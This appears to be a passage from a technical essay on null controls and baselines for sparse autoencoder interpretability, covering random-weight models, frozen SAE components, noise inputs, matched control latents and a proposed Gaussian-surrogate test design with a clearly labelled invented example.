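The reply therefore explains the finding without refuting it. Auto-interpretability scoring rates a word detector as highly as a latent that tracks something more abstract, so the average score can be high even if the model has learned nothing. In the version presented at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomized baselines and measuring how abstract latents are.

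A short calculation shows why word detectors survive random weights. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The directions change, but the sparse list $z$ stays the same. This argument holds for each matrix multiplication, but it is only suggestive for a whole transformer because a random network is not linear.

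The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in a board game need not be rare in the way words are.

#### Random weights also change the covariance

A random-weight model doesn't keep the covariance of the trained model's activations. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 93% of the variance after layer 3 of Pythia-160M, but only about 5% in copies with random weights. An SAE that rebuilt that direction perfectly and explained half of the remaining variance would explain 96.5% of the total variance in the trained model and about 52% in the random one. A difference in total explained variance between the two models could therefore come from the covariance rather than from any features.

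A Gaussian surrogate and a random-weight model are therefore complementary. The surrogate keeps the model's learned covariance but removes all higher-order structure, including word detectors. The random model still has word detectors but lacks the learned covariance. A latent for the word "file" would stand out in a comparison with the surrogate but not with the random model.

### Random parts inside the SAE

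Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model and its activations intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
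- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions stay random, so the SAE can learn only activation thresholds and the decoder.

They trained the SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In their main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The interpretability score measures how accurately a language model predicts, from a latent's description, whether a text activates that latent. Probing measures how well a single latent separates two classes of text. Editing swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and tests whether the model changes the country without changing the language.

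The headline result uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a batch, at layer 12 of Gemma with 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
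| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across all models and layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons does not show that the SAEs perform equally well. The evidence supports a weaker claim than the headline claim, that SAEs can achieve a large part of each score without fully learned directions.

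Comparing the two frozen decoders also shows what the covariance contributes. The covariance-matched version draws its directions from a Gaussian with the covariance of real activations, while the isotropic version does not use that covariance. Matching the covariance raised explained variance by 14 percentage points in this setting and by 16 on Llama, but had little effect on editing.

#### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

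The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline, but it can still learn a lot. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen perpendicular direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 to a given feature.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction reaching a cosine of 1 with a given feature is below $10^{-300}$. They conclude that the baseline must perform well without learning meaningful directions. But the calculation rules out only exact alignment, so every soft-frozen latent could still point partly towards a real feature, with a cosine about 30 times larger than chance.

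Their own results suggest that this freedom matters for editing. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lets each direction turn by only about 18°, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the fully frozen isotropic one. On probing, however, the fully frozen decoder scored higher.

For interpretability, the frozen encoder is a more relevant baseline than the frozen decoder, because people and language models label a latent by the texts that activate it. A frozen decoder still lets the encoder learn when to activate each latent. With a frozen BatchTopK encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the fully trained latents averaged 0.90. Random activation patterns can be interpretable, but much less often than learned ones.

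#### What would a useless SAE score?

The editing score averages how reliably an edit changes the intended attribute and how reliably it leaves other attributes alone. An edit that does nothing fails the first and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5.

One of the frozen-decoder SAEs on Llama happens to serve as a check on the editing scores. Its explained variance was zero and its probing accuracy was exactly at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on Llama and at the later Gemma layer, so close scores there mainly mean that no SAE edited the model well. At layer 12 of Gemma, where editing worked, the frozen-decoder SAE exceeded 0.5 by only about a quarter as much as the trained SAE did.

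#### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known, random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained at least 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of these, a BatchTopK SAE, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

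In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

The method from the section on SAEs and Gaussian data makes the first result less surprising. When all features are equally common, the variance is nearly the same in every direction. In each vector of 100 independent Gaussian coordinates, the 20 largest in absolute value hold 65% of the variance on average, and an SAE with 200 latents could pick them out. The three SAE types that found almost no features therefore explained only a little more variance than this simple scheme would on noise. Korznikov and colleagues did not need a surrogate here because they knew the true features, but for real activations a Gaussian surrogate could similarly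 show how much variance an SAE can explain without finding features.

TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one.

#### A task that random dictionaries fail

Some measures separate learned and random dictionaries much more clearly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE latents to match items between formal systems, such as the same theorem written for two proof assistants. They encoded each item with an SAE, gave more weight to latents that are active on few items, and chose the candidate with the most similar code. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct answer, so 1 is perfect.

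| Task | Random dictionary, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Metamath | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to HOL Light | 0.349 | 0.493 | 0.898 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
| NELL to DBpedia categories | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |

The random dictionary had the same width, sparsity and weighting as the SAE, but did worse on every task. It also did worse than comparing the model's activations directly. The weighting helps explain the difference, because a rare latent is useful for matching only if it is active on the same rare content in both systems, and nothing about a random direction makes that likely.

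The middle column complicates this explanation, because the learned dictionary without the weighting sometimes did worse than the random dictionary with it. The benefit came from combining the learned dictionary with the weighting. A dictionary trained on Gaussian surrogates would be a stricter comparison than a random one, since it could learn the covariance but not which contents recur.

### Noise at the input

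Random weights keep the inputs and remove what the model learned. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2025) instead kept the trained model and removed the structure from its inputs. In *From Noise to Narrative*, they gave 1.3 million images of Gaussian noise to CLIP ViT-B/32, a vision model, and trained an SAE on its activations at each layer. Any structure in those activations must therefore come from the model.

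The SAEs' training data included no activations from natural images. To interpret a latent, Suresh and colleagues ran 50,000 photographs from ImageNet through the model and found the 16 that activated it most. They called the latent interpretable if the labels of those photographs had an average cosine similarity above 0.75 in CLIP's text embedding. They called it steerable if adding its direction to the activations changed the model's top label to the latent's own label for all 32 neutral images.

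Many latents passed the first test, and some also passed the second. SAEs trained with different seeds and settings shared about 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, 14% around layers 5 and 6, and 25% in later layers. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the model imposes familiar concepts on meaningless inputs.

The interpretability test doesn't quite support this, because the photographs, not the noise, determine a latent's label. Similar photographs have similar activations, so the 16 photographs furthest along an arbitrary direction may resemble each other even if the direction did not come from the noise. Neither test includes a comparison with random directions. Some latents in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoders were interpretable, which suggests that the comparison is needed. The steering test is stronger evidence that a direction affects the model, but it does not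 show that noise activates the concept in any meaningful sense.

Heap and colleagues' negative control is close to a text version of this experiment, because it also sends noise through a trained model, but its interpretability scores were near chance. The difference may come from the evaluation. Heap and colleagues also replaced the embeddings when they scored the latents, so no description based on words could predict the latents' activity, whereas Suresh and colleagues scored their latents on real photographs. A noise-trained SAE can therefore look interpretable or meaningless depending on which inputs the analyst uses to label it.

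In a second experiment, Suresh and colleagues trained SAEs on natural inputs and tested them on inputs scrambled by shuffling image patches or short sequences of words. The more thoroughly they scrambled the input, the more latents became active, especially in the middle layers. They interpret the extra latents as extra concepts, but an SAE is trained to represent natural activations sparsely, not unfamiliar ones. Li's vision SAEs also used several times more latents on Gaussian surrogates, where the extra latents could not have represented concepts in the images.

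Gaussian surrogates have to replace the activations themselves, so noise inputs are not a substitute for them. Noise inputs also generally produce activations with a different covariance than natural inputs do.

### Matched control latents

The controls above apply to a whole model or SAE, but a claim about one latent needs a control for that latent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) compares each latent with others from the same SAE that are active about as often and as strongly but have a different label. This holds the model, the SAE and the amount of activity fixed, and removes only the connection between the latent and its proposed meaning.

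The experiments used TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Each latent's label was the next token most overrepresented where the latent was active. A first test, or guard, accepted the latent if that token was more than four times as common there as in the text overall. The guard rejected all 16 artificial latents built to challenge it, including random directions, scrambled latents and nearly inactive ones.

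The second guard was causal. The researchers subtracted a latent's contribution from the activations and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. Let $\Delta L_C$ be the rise where the next token is the labelled one, and $\Delta L_{\neg C}$ the rise elsewhere. The latent passed if $\Delta L_C$ was positive and

$$\frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}]} > 1.96,$$

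where SE is the standard error. They chose the 150 latents with the most overrepresented tokens in each of the four layers. After they excluded those with too few occurrences or no suitable match, 405 remained.

| Model and layer | Labelled latents that pass | Matched controls that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 24% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 54% | 0% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 42% | 2% |
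| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 58% | 0% |
| All | 45% | 0.5% |

The labels therefore contain information about what the latents do, and equal activity cannot explain it. However, more than half of the latents that passed the first guard failed the second.

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the controls. A control latent would pass about 2.5% of the time by chance if removing it affected all predictions equally. The 0.5% pass rate suggests that many controls affected other tokens more than the labelled one, as expected of latents chosen for having different labels. The controls rule out a general effect of removing an active latent, but they are a weak test of whether a label is precise, because a latent for a closely related token would be a stricter comparison.

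The 55% that failed may still be labelled correctly, because the causal test can miss real effects. To check its sensitivity, the researchers used the model's gradients to find directions that should strongly influence the labelled token, then removed them. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M, where 40% of labelled latents passed. In Pythia-410M, removing the gradient directions often had the wrong relative effect, so the check could not validate the test there. The test may detect a smaller share of latents' effects, which are probably weaker than those of the gradient directions. When the researchers activated latents where they were normally inactive, rather than removing them, 65% passed.

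#### Testing a correspondence by rotating it

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tests claims that one model's activations correspond to another's. A common measure, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two sets of activations using only second-order statistics. It doesn't depend on how directions in one model are matched to directions in the other, so randomly rotating a proposed mapping leaves CKA unchanged, even though the rotated mapping predicts the second model's activations worse than always predicting their average would.

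Across four Pythia configurations, 12 of 20 false mappings passed a test that required either high CKA or accurate prediction. The researchers then ran a causal test, changing the first model's activations and using each mapping to make the corresponding change in the second. All four genuine mappings produced matching changes in the outputs, and none of the 20 false ones did.

### The dead salmon

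In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the people's emotions. The analyses had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a more serious form of the same problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations of random networks. Its main example is BERT, an early language model, with random weights. For each of 300 sentences from film reviews, the researchers averaged each layer's activations over the sentence's tokens. They then looked for correlations between principal components of these averages and the sentences' sentiment labels. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. The researchers deliberately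 did not correct for multiple tests, and they expect that doing so would remove these results.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result may well be true, so correcting for multiple tests would not necessarily remove it. In a random network every word still has its own vector, so the average over a sentence contains information about its words, which a classifier can use to distinguish "excellent" from "terrible". The probe shows only that sentiment can be recovered from the words the network received, not that the network computes sentiment.

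The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to the trained network and to copies with random weights, then check whether the trained network's score is unusually high. By the rank formula from the first section, a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 random copies. For SAEs, each copy needs its own SAE. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such a test removes some false discoveries from probing and makes the remaining effects substantially smaller.

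Besides randomizing the whole model, an analyst can randomize one block of layers to see whether that block matters, or use a partly trained model to see when a result appears during training. Randomly rotating the activations preserves their geometry but destroys their alignment with individual neurons. This is a useful control for claims about neurons but a poor one for an SAE, which could rotate its directions to match.

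Beating a random network is still a low standard. A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so rejecting the random-network null has the same limits as rejecting the Gaussian null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* regards non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well, as the deeper problem. Those explanations might all beat the random baseline. For example, two SAEs trained from different seeds could both score far above it and still divide the activations into different latents.

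### Choosing a control

No control covers all the others, so the choice depends on which simpler explanation the analyst wants to rule out.

| Control | Property removed | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian surrogate | All structure beyond the mean and covariance | Is the covariance enough to produce the result? |
| Amplitude-adjusted surrogate | Most dependence between coordinates beyond the covariance | Are the covariance and each coordinate's distribution of values enough? |
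| Elliptical surrogate | Preferred directions after whitening | Are the covariance and varying vector lengths enough? |
| Random weights | Everything the model learned | Would an untrained network give the same result? |
| Frozen decoder | Learned decoder directions | Does the score depend on the directions the SAE learned? |
| Frozen encoder | Most learned control over when latents are active | Would random activation patterns look as interpretable? |
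| Noise inputs | Structure in the images or text | What can the trained network produce without meaningful input? |
| Matched control latents | The link between a latent and its label | Would any equally active latent have the same effect? |
| Rotated mapping | The match between particular directions | Does the score depend on the proposed correspondence? |

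## How would a full surrogate test of an interpretability method be run?

No published study seems to have run a full surrogate test of an interpretability method on a language model's activations. The design below is a proposal, although researchers have already tried or suggested several of its parts. The main obstacle is that people interpret latents by reading text, and surrogate activations don't come from any text.

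### The pairing problem

An auto-interpretability score depends on the passages where a latent is active, but a vector drawn from a Gaussian does not come from any passage. If the analyst assigned surrogate vectors to tokens arbitrarily, no description of the text could predict a latent's activity, and the score would fall to chance.

A description score that falls to chance on surrogate activations is not evidence about higher-order structure. The score also falls to chance if the analyst keeps the real activations and shuffles them among the tokens, because the shuffle breaks the link between vectors and text. Every vector is still in the dataset, so an SAE that processes tokens separately learns the same latents as before.

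Heap and colleagues expected this in their negative control, which gave every token a fresh random embedding. Such a control can show that the scoring procedure works, but not that trained activations contain features. Measures of how well the model predicts the next token from an SAE's reconstructions have a similar problem, because a surrogate vector has no correct next token.

There are three ways around this.

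| Design | SAE trains on | Scores come from | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Surrogates | Held-out surrogates | Does the score require structure that the surrogate lacks? |
| Transfer | Surrogates | Real activations and their text | Does learning from that structure give more interpretable latents? |
| Word averages | Surrogates that keep each word's average activation | Surrogates and their text | Does the score require more than the identity of the current word? |

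### Retraining on surrogates

In the simplest design, the analyst trains one set of SAEs on real activations and another on surrogates, then compares their reconstruction error, sparsity and seed stability, none of which requires reading text. The analyst can test ICA the same way, using kurtosis on held-out tokens as the score.

Seed stability needs the most care because its baseline depends on the metric. *Aligned Training* (2026) finds the closest decoder direction in a second SAE for each latent in the first, then averages the cosines. Several latents can have the same closest match, so a cluster of latents near the first principal component can raise the average. Training SAEs on a Gaussian surrogate would show how large this effect is.

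The SAEs must also start from different random weights. *Aligned Training* reports that the supposedly more stable archetypal SAE got its gains in stability from shared initialization. On surrogate data, shared initialization could make arbitrary directions look reproducible.

Stability also trades off against reconstruction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained much less variance than TopK SAEs at comparable sparsity. A difference in stability between real and surrogate data is therefore easier to interpret if the analyst plots stability against explained variance for both. SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2 serve as a baseline in the same paper, and a covariance-matched surrogate would be a natural second baseline.

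### Applying a surrogate dictionary to real text

In the transfer design, the analyst trains an SAE on surrogates, freezes it, and runs it on real activations. Unlike surrogates, real activations have corresponding text, so the usual description scores apply. If the surrogate-trained latents score as well as latents trained on real activations, the SAE didn't need higher-order structure to find directions that people can describe.

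A dictionary trained on surrogate data could score highly even if the real activations are not Gaussian. The analyst applies it to the real activations, which still have their higher-order structure, and even an arbitrary direction may respond to texts that resemble one another. This was a weakness in the interpretation of Suresh and colleagues' noise-trained SAEs, but in this test the surrogate score serves as the baseline that the real SAE has to beat.

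Li ran a version of this design on vision encoders and found that almost no surrogate latent had the same effect on the output as its match. Li also planned to compare meanings by naming latents from outlines of labelled objects in the photographs and checking whether matched latents kept the same name, but more than nine in ten latents got no name. Language-model descriptions might name more of them, because they aren't limited to a fixed list of objects.

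The encoder learned its thresholds on Gaussian data, so some latents may be active much more or less often than intended on real activations. This could lower their scores even if their directions are good. The analyst should report results with the original thresholds and with thresholds reset on real training data. The reset thresholds could be chosen so that each latent is active as often as a randomly chosen latent from the real SAE. Comparing the results with those from a dictionary of random directions with the same covariance would show whether training on the surrogate helped at all.

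### Keeping each word's average

The third design builds the link to text into the surrogate. Let $t(i)$ be the vocabulary entry at token $i$, which for simplicity I will call a word, and let $m_{t(i)}$ be the average activation of that word. The surrogate keeps this average and replaces the remainder, using the shared-covariance compromise from the section on Gaussian surrogates with each word as a group:

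$$x_i = m_{t(i)} + e_i, \qquad x'_i = m_{t(i)} + e'_i, \qquad e'_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_W),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the real remainders $e_i$ over all words.

Word detectors still work on this surrogate, and descriptions can still predict when they activate. A latent that detects "file" only in legal documents can't work, because the surrogate treats all occurrences of the word alike. The design therefore tests whether a method finds anything beyond the current word.

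*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) uses a similar construction for images, generating samples that match the mean and covariance of each class. Networks classified images largely by these statistics early in training and became sensitive to higher-order ones later. The paper also tests Pythia models on text generated from the frequencies of single tokens and of adjacent pairs. Activation surrogates could keep the average activation for each pair of adjacent tokens, which would preserve some context.

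Word identity can account for sophisticated results. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a linear probe on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 from the embeddings of their names, before any layer had processed them.

The test can also be run without any new training. The analyst takes an SAE already trained on real activations, runs it on the word-average surrogate, and scores its existing descriptions there. Latents that keep their scores depend only on the word. The scoring should include examples where the same word appears but the latent is inactive. Otherwise, a description that names only the word may score well even for a latent that also depends on context.

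Rare words need separate treatment because their averages are noisy. An average over ten occurrences retains about a tenth of the remainder's variance as noise, compared with 1% for 100 occurrences, and the surrogate repeats that noise every time the word appears. The analyst could leave rarer words out of both datasets, but the result would then not apply to them.

#### Knockoffs

Knockoffs offer another way to keep text attached. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, made artificial copies of an SAE's latents rather than of the model's activations. Each copy depends partly on the real values for the same text, so the text's label still applies. If $X$ holds the centred latent values and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, the copies are

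$$\tilde X = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + \text{Gaussian noise},$$

with noise chosen so that $\tilde X$ also has covariance $\Sigma$. The diagonal matrix $S$ controls how much each copy differs from its original. A classifier then receives both sets, and a latent counts as a discovery if its weight exceeds its copy's weight by a large enough margin. Cases where the copy wins by the same margin provide an estimate of the number of false discoveries.

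Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of a Pythia-70M SAE on 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. The method selected 129 as relevant to sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. That target requires copies of the latents that are statistically interchangeable with the originals. Gaussian copies can't fully meet this requirement because the latents are nonnegative and often zero. The 383 latents that weren't selected aren't necessarily noise, since a latent can represent something other than sentiment.

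Knockoffs can help choose latents from an existing SAE for a labelled task. They don't test whether the SAE needed higher-order structure to learn those latents, since the SAE has already learned from the real activations.

### Ordering the surrogates

A single Gaussian surrogate shows whether a score depends on anything beyond the covariance, but not what else it depends on. A series of surrogates that keep progressively more of the activations' structure can narrow this down.

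| Surrogate | Also keeps | If the score recovers here, it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Nothing | The covariance |
| Elliptical | Each token's length after whitening | Variation in the scale of whole vectors |
| Amplitude-adjusted | Each coordinate's distribution of values | Heavy tails or thresholds in individual coordinates |
| Token-conditional | Each word's average activation | The identity of the current word |

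If no surrogate reproduces the score, it depends on something they all lack, such as context.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) is a precedent in image classification. It compares the CIFAR-10 photographs with three increasingly realistic artificial versions, ranging from samples drawn from one Gaussian per class to generated images. Networks trained on each version then classify real photographs, so the experiment combines an ordered series with the transfer design.

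For a score $T$, the share of the gap that surrogate $s$ recovers is

$$R_s = \frac{T_s - T_{\text{Gaussian}}}{T_{\text{real}} - T_{\text{Gaussian}}}.$$

This ratio is 0 for the Gaussian surrogate and 1 when a surrogate matches the real data. It is useful only if the gap in the denominator is much larger than the variation between runs.

A score can fall from one step to the next because a later surrogate does not always keep everything an earlier one kept. For example, a token-conditional surrogate with Gaussian remainders does not keep the exact lengths from the elliptical step or the values from the amplitude-adjusted one. If both vector length and word identity seem to matter, the analyst can combine the two controls by keeping the word averages and the whitened length of each remainder while randomizing the remainder's direction.

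Recovery also shows only that the preserved structure is sufficient. The real SAE might reach the same score in another way.

### A hypothetical result

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher trains TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on real activations and on each surrogate. The first two scores come from the retraining design, and the description score comes from the transfer design, where chance is 0.50. Brackets show the gap from the real data, in percentage points for the first two columns. Repeated runs differ by about one percentage point in those columns and by about 0.01 in the description score.

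| Training data (invented results) | Variance unexplained | Latents shared between seeds | Description score on real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40% (20) | 4% (36) | 0.62 (0.18) |
| Elliptical | 38% (18) | 4% (36) | 0.62 (0.18) |
| Amplitude-adjusted | 34% (14) | 12% (28) | 0.66 (0.14) |
| Token-conditional | 24% (4) | 34% (6) | 0.78 (0.02) |
| Real | 20% | 40% | 0.80 |

The SAE explains 80% of the variance of real activations and 60% of the variance of Gaussian ones, so the covariance alone could account for three quarters of the 80%. The covariance can account for very little of the seed stability, which almost disappears on the Gaussian surrogate.

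The elliptical surrogate recovers very little of the gap, which rules out varying vector length as the main explanation. Keeping each coordinate's values recovers 30% of the gap in unexplained variance and 22% of the gap in stability. Keeping the word averages makes the largest difference, raising recovery to 80% for unexplained variance, 83% for stability and 89% for the description score.

The researcher could conclude that the SAE finds reproducible structure beyond the covariance, and that word identity is enough to produce most of it. The remaining four points of unexplained variance are well above the variation between runs, so the SAE also uses something else, which could be context, position, or the non-Gaussian shape of the remainders. The 0.02 gap in description score is too close to the variation between runs to support a claim about context.

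If the token-conditional SAEs had instead left 37% unexplained and shared 5% of their latents, word identity would explain very little. Context would be a much stronger candidate explanation, and a sensible next step would be to test surrogates that keep averages for pairs of words.

### Practical requirements

#### Data and tuning

Real and surrogate SAEs should be trained on the same number of distinct tokens and for the same number of steps. An analyst can keep drawing new Gaussian vectors but must reuse real activations once they run out. Li drew as many Gaussian tokens as there were real ones. For SigLIP, training passed over 784,000 tokens about 100 times, so drawing new Gaussian vectors throughout would have made the surrogate SAE less likely to overfit than the real one.

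Using the same hyperparameters for every dataset may be unfair if the researcher chose them for real activations. It is fairer to tune the method separately on each dataset, with the same search over learning rates and penalties and the same selection rule, such as the lowest validation error at 32 active latents. The comparison without retuning is also worth reporting, since a gap that disappears after retuning came from the hyperparameters.

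Testing latents requires dividing the data into three parts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train SAEs, 20% to label latents and 20% to test the labels. This ensures that labels aren't tested on the examples that suggested them, but it requires a lot of text. Of 600 selected latents, 191 had too few relevant examples in the test data. Each document should stay within one part, because neighbouring tokens are correlated.

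#### How many surrogates?

A one-sided 5% test needs 19 surrogates, so running all four kinds with five seeds per surrogate would mean training 380 SAEs. Testing three scores at four steps would make 12 comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would raise the number of surrogates needed to 239 per step.

Choosing one main comparison is more practical. Training two SAEs, with different seeds, on the real data and on each of 19 Gaussian surrogates requires 40 SAEs. The real data should get exactly two seeds because averaging over more would make its score less variable than the surrogates' scores. Three draws of each of the other surrogates add 18 SAEs, which is enough to estimate the size of the gaps but not to test each one at the 5% level.

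*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its own controls need at most one forward pass. Surrogate tests of SAEs take more compute because each surrogate requires training a new SAE. Small SAEs may be enough for a first test. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on 100 million tokens, and a subset of their experiments gave similar results with a billion.

#### Checking the procedure

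Before the main comparison, the researcher should test the whole procedure on data with known answers. One check is to treat a Gaussian surrogate as the real dataset. Over many repetitions, a test at the 5% level should reject the null hypothesis at most about 5% of the time.

Checking that the test can detect real structure requires data with known features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides artificial activations with such features and measures recovery by pairing each SAE direction with one true direction and averaging the pairs' absolute cosine similarities. The test should distinguish these activations from their surrogates. Gradually weakening the features would then show how small an effect the test can detect, which is needed to interpret a failure to reject the null hypothesis.

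Li checked the comparison of latents in a similar way. In one copy of each SAE, Li reordered and rescaled the latents without changing what they contributed, and all 640 sampled pairs passed. In another, Li kept the decoder directions but shuffled the encoders, and none of that copy's 640 pairs passed.

#### Decisions fixed in advance

Before looking at the comparison, the researcher should fix choices such as the layer, the sparsity, the main score and the surrogate for the main test. The researcher should also decide how large a gap would count as important and how much recovery would count as complete. For instance, the plan might require the confidence interval for $R_s$ to lie above 0.9 before a score counts as recovered.

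Li's study is a useful model. It used a separate development setting to fit one of its rules, fixed three comparisons before measuring the main settings, and marked every later analysis as post hoc. For matched latents to count as better than a control, their pass rate had to exceed the control's rate $q$ by

$$\min\left\{0.1,\ \tfrac{1-q}{2}\right\}.$$

With a control rate of zero, the required margin was 10 percentage points. The matched rate at layer 6 of DINOv2 was 11.9%, which met the requirement, but the lower end of its 95% interval was 9.6%. A stricter plan would require the whole interval to exceed the margin.
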